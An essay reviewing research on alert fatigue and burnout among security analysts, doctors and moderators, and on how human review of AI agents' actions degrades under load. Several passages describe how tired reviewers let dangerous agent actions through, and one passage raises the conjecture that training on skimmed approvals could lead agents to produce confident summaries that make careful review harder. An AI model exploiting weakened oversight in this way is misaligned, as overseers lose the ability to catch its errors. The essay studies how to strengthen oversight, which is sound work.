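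In *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017) describe a typical shift through Adam, a composite of analysts they worked alongside. Adam has to review every alert, but he can't choose how to respond. He looks up the procedure and sends the infected machine to be wiped and reinstalled, although he would have liked to try a better response. When he was new, he tried to investigate alerts himself but repeatedly lacked access to the systems he needed. He now escalates difficult alerts and closes the easy ones quickly, because his managers count how many he closes.

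### What counts as a false alarm

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners for *99% False Positives*, then interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of them in Britain. These are some of the survey answers:

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My tools often report security events that did not happen | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts | 4 | 4 | 12 |
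| My tools often miss real events | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Detection and first analysis need a human as well as automated systems | 2 | 0 | 18 |

Alahmadi and colleagues thought it odd that people who complained of so many false alarms did not call the systems inadequate. Both answers can be true, since a tool can catch most attacks and still raise many false alarms. But when the researchers asked about it in interviews, they learned that analysts used "false positive" to mean two different things.

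Sometimes a detection rule is wrong, and nothing relevant to security has happened. In other cases, which one interviewee called benign triggers, the rule has found what it was written to find, but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, one rule looks for "drop table", a database command that attackers use to destroy data. A customer of one centre sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, so every sale set off an alert. The centre could not switch off the rule because it also catches real attacks.

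A lead analyst said that 99% of his centre's alerts were false positives, "but we still have to look at them." Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these were benign triggers. Nobody had counted them, and the main evidence is that an incident responder at a different company said from experience that benign triggers were very common. The 99% figure is one person's estimate for one centre. In the survey, one respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

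The company that sells a detection tool can correct a faulty rule, but preventing benign triggers takes knowledge of the customer, such as what it sells or which days its staff work. Hospital allergy alerts have the same problem when a drug matches an allergy in the patient's record but the doctor knows the patient has taken it safely.

Some benign triggers reveal a real weakness. Interviewees described large numbers of alerts about outdated versions of Java, a widely used programming platform, at companies that had many old versions installed. If a company has already decided to accept that weakness, the analyst has to keep closing the same correct alert without being able to change anything.

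Analysts may also lack the information to tell a benign trigger from an attack. Five of the seven centres belonged to firms that monitor other organisations' networks, so they depended on what each customer was willing to share. One interviewee said an analyst might never see the network diagrams of a customer with classified systems. At the same centre, analysts traced a surge of unusual network traffic to a new security tool that nobody had told them about.

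Analysts at monitoring firms also feel pressure to report anything suspicious, because they fear fines or looking incompetent if they miss something. This is the opposite of the pressure on a reviewer who learns to object less because every wrong stop brings a complaint. The monitoring firm takes the blame for a miss, while a needless warning takes up the customer's staff time. The analysts therefore pass many of their false alarms on to the customer, whose staff must review them again.

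Analysts can fail to act on even a correct warning at this later stage. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from Target, an American retailer. Its new malware detector had raised an alert, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also turned off the detector's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alert. That is plausible, but the Bangalore team had taken it seriously, so the case is weak evidence that frequent false alarms had worn analysts down.

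### Too many alerts or too little authority

Alahmadi and colleagues argue that checking so many alerts is tedious enough to cause burnout, but their interviews were about alert quality and did not measure burnout. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed security staff for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and found strong disagreements between managers and analysts. According to a summary in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), their interviewees did not regard false alarms as a primary problem. They described managers who focused on metrics and analysts who cared more about usable tools and what was practical.

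Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015) also blame management in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, the best-known account of burnout among analysts. They studied a corporate security centre for six months by having computer science students, trained in fieldwork by an anthropologist, take jobs there as analysts. Within a few weeks, the team mostly found boredom rather than the exciting investigations under time pressure they had expected.

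Their explanation is a vicious cycle that starts with restricted authority. Managers give privileged access only to analysts whose skill they trust, so junior analysts must follow the standard procedure even when an attack does not fit it. They have no chance to work out new responses, and so learn little from handling more cases. Because their skills stay low, managers have reason to keep withholding access. Analysts lose morale and eventually leave. Their replacements have less experience and have yet to earn managers' trust, so high turnover is likely to make managers restrict authority further.

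Managers behave this way because they must protect the organisation and justify the centre's budget to senior executives, and the number of alerts closed is an easy figure to show them. Standard procedures help newcomers and help teams work together. They become a problem when experienced analysts are still not allowed to question them, particularly as attackers change their methods. In the centres that the students joined, the techniques in fraudulent emails changed almost weekly.

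Exhaustion from volume is a different problem from the vicious cycle. An analyst with full authority and interesting cases can still have too many of them, as curl's security team did once the reports it received improved. The vicious cycle can burn people out on a fairly light load. The first fieldworker handled about 15 malware incidents a day, and each took around ten minutes because he had to search 70 gigabytes of daily records to find out which device was involved and when. Although this was only two or three hours' work a day, he was frustrated and burned out within a few weeks.

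His case shows that this kind of distress does not require a high volume of alerts, but it fits the cycle poorly. A few weeks is too short for an analyst's skills to stagnate and for his manager to lose trust in him as a result. Thimmaraju and colleagues offer a better explanation for his case, arguing that people become bored when their skills far exceed the difficulty of the work and anxious when the work far exceeds their skills, and that either can lead to burnout if it continues. A computer science student who spends hours matching records is probably bored. If this explanation is right, two analysts who close the same alerts could burn out for opposite reasons. However, Thimmaraju and colleagues did not test the idea on analysts. Their data are 106 job advertisements, which show what employers ask for.

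When analysts burn out from too many alerts, exhaustion probably comes first. In the cycle described in the 2017 account, they first feel that they are achieving nothing, and the repetitive work then exhausts them. Maslach's definition of burnout includes both exhaustion and this feeling, but a day off would help an overworked analyst more than one whose work never leads anywhere.

Participant observation is useful here because analysts are often reluctant to talk openly to outsiders, and a researcher who does the job can see when a request for access is refused and what the analyst does next. But the 2015 model comes mainly from one centre. The team also compared it with field notes from a university's security centre and found that it explained the symptoms there. This makes the model more credible, though researchers who already have an explanation in mind may easily find support for it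 in their notes. A stricter test would use the model to predict which centres will lose the most analysts.

### Machine-generated work and burnout

The clearest measurements of how burnout varies with machine-generated work come from doctors. *Physicians' Well-Being Linked To In-Basket Messages Generated By Algorithms* (Tai-Seale et al., 2019) reports that doctors at a large Californian practice received an average of 243 messages a week in their electronic records inbox. The records system generated 114 of these, colleagues sent 53 and patients sent 30. The messages came from a six-week period in 2016, and 934 physicians answered the accompanying survey (Physician's Weekly, 2019).

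In the survey, 36% of the doctors reported symptoms of burnout. Those who received more than the average number of system-generated messages had a 40% higher probability of burnout and a 38% higher probability of planning to cut their clinical hours. The 40% is a relative increase. If half the doctors were above the average, an overall rate of 36% would mean a rate of about 30% among those with fewer messages and 42% among those with more.

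The study was observational, so it cannot show that the messages caused the burnout. Doctors with more or sicker patients may receive more automatic messages and have harder jobs. Doctors who saw their workplace as positive were less likely to report burnout, but burned-out doctors may judge their workplace more harshly. An inbox message is also less binding than a required review, because a decision does not necessarily wait for the doctor's response.

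Studies of security staff are smaller. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), which examines what security workers write to each other online about burnout, summarises several of them. In a 2024 study by Arora and Hastings, 22 of 50 practitioners (44%) reported severe work-related stress and burnout. They mostly blamed the nature of the work, unsupportive workplaces and unrealistic expectations. Even if the sample was random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 31% to 58%.

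Nepal and colleagues (2024) linked burnout among incident responders to job demands and poor sleep, and found that the unpredictable timing of incidents was a leading source of stress. According to Thimmaraju and colleagues, the study covered 35 responders, who also suffered from changing priorities, unclear goals, and too little feedback and recognition. Removing pointless alerts would help with few of these problems, unless those alerts were waking people at night. Poor sleep could be a result of burnout as well as a cause.

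Commercial surveys report higher figures. Thimmaraju and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Tines in which 71% of analysts said they were burned out. Tines sells automation software to security teams, so it has an interest in showing that they need it.

None of these surveys can separate the effect of alert volume from the effect of restricted authority. A trial could do so by randomly assigning teams to three groups. The first would receive fewer pointless alerts, the second would receive the usual number but have more access and more freedom to depart from procedure, and the third would continue as before. Researchers could measure burnout at the start and again after a year, and track whether either change kept analysts from leaving.

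The evidence about people who check AI output is less direct. It rests mainly on comparisons with jobs like these, and on complaints such as those of open-source maintainers who spent hours on false security reports generated by AI models. Tai-Seale and colleagues studied software-generated messages, not the output of today's language models. Doctors could react differently to a message containing a draft answer, which they may handle faster but must check for mistakes.

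### When the material itself does the harm

Content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a social media site, also review large numbers of items quickly under fixed rules. Volume and lack of control can wear them down too, but much of the harm comes from the violent or abusive material they have to look at.

Reducing pointless reviews would therefore not solve the problem for moderators. Suppose a moderator sees 500 posts a day, of which 50 are violent. Software that removes the 450 harmless posts leaves the moderator with the same 50 violent ones. If the employer fills the freed time with more posts that the software could not clear, the moderator will see many more than 50 violent ones. The same change would usually help a security analyst, because real attacks are more interesting to investigate than false alarms and are seldom upsetting to look at.

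Tiered review can thus make a moderator's work worse even as it improves the hit rate. Limiting each person's exposure to disturbing material would help more, as would software that handles the worst of it without anyone seeing it.

### Letting analysts automate their own work

The same fieldwork produced one of the few remedies that researchers have tried in a working security centre. Sundaramurthy and colleagues worked with the analysts to build a simple portal that collected the records for each malware incident and filled in the ticket. The analyst no longer had to work out which device was infected, who used it and when the infection happened. This cut a ten-minute task to ten seconds. For 15 incidents a day, the total fell from two and a half hours to two and a half minutes.

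The portal satisfied the manager, who wanted incidents closed promptly, and left the analysts more time for investigations that required thought. Sundaramurthy and colleagues say that it dealt with the cause of burnout in this case, but their evidence is the time saved, and they give no measurement of burnout before and after. The evidence also comes from a single centre, where one person had been handling these incidents by hand.

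The portal then caused a new problem. It looked easy to use, so the manager told an analyst who worked on regulatory compliance to handle malware incidents too. This was outside his job description and expertise, and the portal was still too technical for him. The team redesigned it with his help, and he was then able to do the work and had gained a new skill. Without the redesign, the portal would have relieved one analyst but left another with work he felt unable to do. *Turning Contradictions into Innovations* reports that some of the team's other innovations failed, and argues that analysts and managers will accept a new tool only if it meets the needs of both, including needs that neither has stated.

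Analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews also valued alerts from rules they had written themselves for a particular customer, which combined evidence from several sources. They had less respect for alerts from commercial tools, which often came with a one-sentence description. The reasoning behind these alerts was secret, so analysts had to guess why they had appeared. Writing rules takes skill and gives analysts some control over what arrives in the queue, so it could both reduce the number of alerts and weaken the vicious cycle, though the interviews cannot show that it reduced burnout.

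Sundaramurthy and colleagues recommend that managers also give less skilled analysts more access gradually, without waiting for them to become experts. This carries some risk because an inexperienced analyst with privileged access can do damage. Promotion is a more common response to burnout, but it leaves the same queue to another analyst, and the 2015 study found that it dealt only with the symptoms.

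### What AI triage changes

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes analysts who cope with too many poor alerts by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. A skilled attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots. At the centre with the furniture-selling customer, for instance, suppressing the "drop table" rule would have spared analysts an alert for every sale but also hidden a real attack on the database.

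AI can filter alerts more selectively. According to the same survey of research, machine learning can recognise patterns in past false alarms and link scattered events to a single attack, while language models can summarise incidents and draft playbooks. Centres were slow to adopt such tools at first. Only two of the 20 practitioners in the 2022 survey used any based on machine learning, and interviewees' reasons included false alarms and a lack of training data. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* examines how practitioners now see the abilities and risks of language models, and what changes they expect. These opinions can show whether analysts welcome the tools, but not whether fewer analysts burn out.

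The effect on burnout probably depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. The portal gathered facts and left the analyst to work out how and why an attack had happened. An AI system that does the same should give analysts more interesting work, as long as managers do not use the time saved to raise the number of alerts each person must close. But if the AI investigates and the analyst only confirms its verdict, the analyst has even less chance to learn than Adam did. The centre might then close alerts faster while its analysts became more bored and less able to notice when the AI was wrong.

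## How the failures reinforce each other, and how to detect and reduce them

An analyst who only confirms an AI's verdicts could become careless, lose skill and burn out, and each of these problems could make the others worse. How likely this is depends on the kind of review, and the cases differ a great deal:

| Review | Volume | Share harmful or wrong | Room for judgement | Feedback on errors | What got worse | Evidence |
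|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug alerts | Nearly 1,000 a year per New York clinician | Unknown, probably low | Little for most alerts | Rare | Acceptance of care reminders, as their number per visit rose | Large observational studies; few judged whether overrides were right |
| Breast screening | At least 5,000 women a year per English reader | 0.3% to 0.9% | High | Regular audits and reviews of missed cancers | Nothing clearly, within a session | Very large randomised trial, covering hours and not years |
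| Coding-agent commands | Dozens to hundreds a day | Unknown, probably very low | Little | Only when damage is visible | Dangerous commands stopped, from about 17% to 5% | One company study that compared different testers |
| AI-written code | Doubled per reviewer at one firm | Unknown | High | Slow and incomplete | Share of code a person reviewed, from 89% to 68% | Good on workload, weak on missed faults |
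| Insurance refusals | 300,000 in two months at Cigna | Unknown | Almost none in practice | Only from appeals | No decline reported; reviews were already very brief | Investigative reporting that Cigna disputes |
| Colonoscopy with AI | Moderate | At least 22% to 28% of patients have a growth | High | Little about missed growths | Unassisted detection in Poland, but not clearly in Norway | Small studies without a comparison group |
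| Airline pilots | Hours of monitoring per flight | Faults are rare | High when something fails | Mainly in simulators | Probably navigation and fault-finding | Small simulator studies without earlier measurements |
| Security alerts | Every alert the tools raise | 1% to 25%, by two practitioners' estimates | Little for junior analysts | Mostly counts of closed alerts | Morale | Fieldwork and interviews; no measurement of missed attacks |

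Breast screening shows that high volume and rare harm do not explain the pattern by themselves. Screening readers have more to judge than someone approving a command, and they find out about cancers they missed. Because screening has both advantages, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Code review would be a more informative comparison, since reviewers have plenty to judge but get slow feedback. However, nobody has measured what share of faults they catch.

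### A loop with missing links

The failures could form a loop. Reviewers who skim get less practice in judging, so they lose skill and find each careful review harder. A backlog builds up, and experienced people burn out and leave. Their successors know less, rely more on the machine and skim even more.

| Link | Status | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Too many items lead to skimming | Measured | Reminders per visit and pull requests at one firm, though breast screening is an exception |
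| Skimming reduces practice | Conjectured | No measurement of how much practice careful reading provides |
| Less practice reduces skill | Partly measured | Mixed results from pilots and colonoscopists, none from full-time reviewers |
| Less skill makes reviews slower or harder | Conjectured | No timing of the same reviewers before and after a loss of skill |
| Backlog causes burnout | Partly measured | More burnout among doctors with more automated messages, in an observational study |
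| Burnout drives out experienced reviewers | Conjectured | Accounts of analysts leaving, without counts by experience |
| Inexperienced successors rely more on the machine | Partly measured | Experiments with AI advice, but no study of staff turnover |

No study in the table followed one group of reviewers around the whole loop. Even if every link exists, the decline need not keep growing. Suppose each of the seven links passes on 80% of a change. One trip around the loop would then return 21% of the original change (0.8 to the seventh power). A 10-point fall in performance would cause a further fall of 2.1 points, then 0.4, and the total would level off at about 12.7 points. The decline would continue without limit only if each trip returned a change at least as large as the one that started it.

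The link between practice and skill could become more important as AI improves. In a mathematical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people gain skill by working through cases that the AI gets wrong and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To maintain their skill, they must work through at least this share of all cases:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how much skill people gain from a failure, and *γ* is how much they lose on a case left to the AI. If they gain ten times as much from a failure as they lose on a case left to the AI, they would have to work through 33% of cases when the AI fails 20% of the time, 67% when it fails 5% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The paper's own estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten.

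These shares depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If people learn a tenth as much from checking a correct answer as from working through a failure, the 91% drops to 48%. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from correct answers as from failures. Results from the colonoscopy studies vary too much to give realistic values for either rate.

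For the last link in the table, *The Institutional Window* cites an experiment in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestions were misleading. This is strong evidence of automation bias in inexperienced readers, but it does not show that a team relies more on AI when its experienced members leave.

Mitchell and colleagues propose another loop, which involves the AI's training. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which would make careful review harder still. This is also a conjecture, and they did not measure it in their paper.

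### When more requests mean less safety

The fastest part of the loop takes hours rather than years. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose answers get worse as requests accumulate. Software called a guard scores each of an AI agent's actions for risk, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to the reviewer.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called their capacity. After that, the share they catch falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, which for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 happens at the 65th request. Dangerous actions therefore get through when the guard sends too few actions for review, and also when it sends so many that the tired reviewer approves dangerous ones.

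Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39%.

Turan emphasises that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Two-thirds of the actions were risky enough to need approval or blocking, so the best percentages would differ in ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless. Turan was also the only person to label the actions, and three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which were risky.

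The model also assumes no recovery, so a reviewer who reaches 20% stays there. More requests do harm only if they come before a dangerous one, so if the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would not reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. A team can sort a queue of insurance claims by risk, but an agent that needs permission for its next step cannot wait for the whole day's requests.

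Real reviewers do not all follow Turan's curve. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start, and screening readers showed no clear fall in detection within a session. To find its own best level of review, an organisation would have to measure how its reviewers' hit rate changes with load.

### Reviewing 20, 100 or 1,000 actions

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful, and software ranks all 1,000 by risk. One person can review the riskiest 20, the riskiest 100 or all of them, and the hit rate falls as the person reviews more actions.

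| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Hit rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Riskiest 100 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Reviewing only 20 actions guarantees that four harmful ones get through, but it still stops nearly five times as many as reviewing everything.

Different hit rates could reverse this. Reviewing everything would be best if the reviewer could stop more than 48% of the harmful actions at that volume, with the other hit rates unchanged. Reviewing 100 would beat reviewing 20 if the hit rate at 100 were above 60%. It is also uncertain how much a shorter list helps. Shortening the list made no clear difference in Yan's experiment, though even the full list of 18 actions may have been too short to tire anyone.

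The result also depends on a good ranking. If the top 20 contained only four harmful actions, the reviewer would stop 3.2 of them and would do better to review 100 actions. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top 20 would contain 0.2 harmful actions on average, and reviewing everything would be the best of the three options. AI ranking worked well in the Swedish screening trial, where, in the interim results, the 7% of examinations with the highest risk scores contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. But Claude Code's classifier could not distinguish permissible actions from unauthorised ones when Ji and colleagues tested it on ambiguous instructions.

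The best number of actions to review also depends on severity. Reviewing 100 would prevent more damage than reviewing 20 if each of the four harmful actions outside the top 20 were more than 1.8 times as damaging as each of the six inside it. Reviewing everything would prevent more damage than reviewing 20 only if each of those four were more than 10.5 times as damaging.

Finally, the organisation could hire more reviewers. Ten people reviewing 100 actions each would together stop five harmful actions if they all had a hit rate of 50%, slightly more than one person would stop by reviewing the riskiest 20. But only 1% of the actions they reviewed would be harmful, compared with 8% of the riskiest 100, so the low-prevalence effect could push their hit rate below 50%.

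An AI's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system's mistakes were probably easier to pick out. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon draw a similar conclusion from their economic research. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people know where to look.

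### How to detect decay

Approval rates and review times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Approvals can rise because the items have improved. Reviews can also get faster without a clear loss of detection, as they did in English breast screening.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at combinations of signs. For example, review time might fall while approvals stay constant, or fail to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers might also stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. These patterns are reasons to investigate, but review time could also fall while approvals stay constant because a skilled reviewer is working with an improving agent.

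Research on hospital alerts has the same weakness. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors. Only one gave an explicit measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

The distinction affects which remedy a hospital should choose. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest overall override rate. They argue that fatigued doctors would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate, so these doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, making the severity clearer could help more than removing alerts. By the same reasoning, Birmingham's nearly uniform override rates are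 consistent with fatigue but don't prove it.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. The baseline helps to distinguish fatigue from, for example, the effects of a busy winter. They call the proposal hypothetical and want others to test whether such falls accompany overload, desensitisation or distrust.

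A measure of decline also does not detect reviewers who were poor from the start. Doctors who never read the claims would show no decline, and neither would a screener who misses rare targets from the first session. An organisation therefore needs to know the hit rate itself as well as its trend.

Planted test items can provide both, as long as the organisation also counts wrong stops on harmless items. The main difficulty is planting enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 60%, an organisation needs about 80 planted items before the fall and 80 after it. At two a day, each set would take eight working weeks. Pooling results from a team would be faster but could hide one person's decline.

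*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have enough time and resources. A large gap would suggest that workload or working conditions are the problem. If reviewers miss the same items even with plenty of time, they more likely need training or better information.

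This monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may then learn to recognise the test items instead of reading everything carefully. They would have less reason to do so if a missed item led to a break or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, rather than discipline.

### What the remedies cost

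Researchers have tested some of the proposed remedies, but seldom in the jobs where people would use them:

| Remedy | Tested? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer pointless alerts | Yes, mostly in before-and-after studies | May remove a useful warning |
| Tiered review | Yes, in a large screening trial | Less scrutiny of items that the ranking gets wrong |
| Planted test items | Yes, as a measure; doubtful as a way to improve detection | More false alarms, and surveillance |
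| Fixed breaks | Yes, at an airport, where detection was about the same with self-chosen breaks | Staff time |
| Deliberate friction | Yes, in experiments | Slower work that users may dislike |
| Rewards for checking | Yes, in an experiment | More mental effort and fewer finished tasks |
| Practice without AI | Not against constant use of AI | Loss of the AI's help during practice |
| Rotation | No trial in the studies discussed here | Training, and less experience in each job |
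| Role separation | No trial in the studies discussed here | A second person who may know less about the task |

Deliberate friction makes reviewers think before they can approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds or, as the EDPS also proposed, having them record their own decision first. They cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which found that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI. They also note early evidence that users may prefer systems without these measures.

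Friction is practical for only a few items. An extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 actions adds more than eight hours, while the same delay on only the riskiest 20 adds ten minutes. People could also get used to a question that is always worded the same way, just as Birmingham's doctors picked a stock reason for overriding allergy alerts.

Paying reviewers for correct results becomes expensive as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a final output that is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of errors, and a reviewer who skips it catches none. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking changes the result in 8% of cases, so the bonus for a correct result must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum bonus rises to $125 at an error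 rate of 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer also has to pay it for nearly every item, because nearly every result is correct whether or not anyone checked.

A bonus for catching planted errors would avoid this problem, because the employer decides how often those errors appear. But rewards can make the work more tiring. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), incentives to use independent judgement improved the combined performance of people and AI, but also increased participants' mental load and reduced the number of tasks they completed. Completing fewer tasks could be a serious drawback for a team that already has a backlog.

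Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. It should relieve boredom and might preserve skill, but it also gives each person fewer cases of each kind. That could be a disadvantage in work such as breast screening, where readers in England must read a minimum number of cases each year.

Role separation assigns review to someone who does not benefit from the approval. This would address the conflict of interest of insurers' medical directors, though it suits coding agents less well. The programmer who wants the task finished has a reason to approve too quickly, but also knows best what the agent was supposed to do. An independent reviewer would have to learn this first.

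Rotation, role separation and scheduled breaks do not depend on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired, an advantage that Mitchell and colleagues point out. A workload limit has the same advantage. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. This prevents the organisation from clearing a backlog by approving requests faster, but the organisation loses some of the speed it bought the agents for. Reid and colleagues do not report a test of the limit.

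### Dropping reviews that use no judgement

The easiest remedy is to stop asking for reviews where the reviewer has nothing to decide. Reid and colleagues propose leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills.

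Some hospital evidence suggests that dropping empty reviews is safe. Singapore's nurses had no power to act on their allergy prompts, and the interruptions from Iowa's alert about drugs on hold had no measurable benefit. Before dropping a review, an organisation can look for similar evidence that reviewers lack the power to change the outcome, or that outcomes stay the same when the review is switched off for a trial period. A high approval rate is not enough to justify dropping a review, because the few refusals may be valuable.

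If reviewers lack power or information they should have, it may be better to provide it than to remove the review. Dropping the doctor's signature on Cigna's refusals would make the process more honest, but patients would still not get the medical judgement they were owed. A review may also have a purpose other than catching errors, such as making refusals expensive or giving someone a hearing, and an organisation that removed the review would need another way to achieve it.

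Dropping reviews also makes it harder to notice when the ranking is wrong. In the example with 1,000 actions, four of the 980 that nobody reviews are harmful. An auditor who checked a random 20 of the 980 each day would need about four working weeks for an 80% chance of seeing a harmful action.
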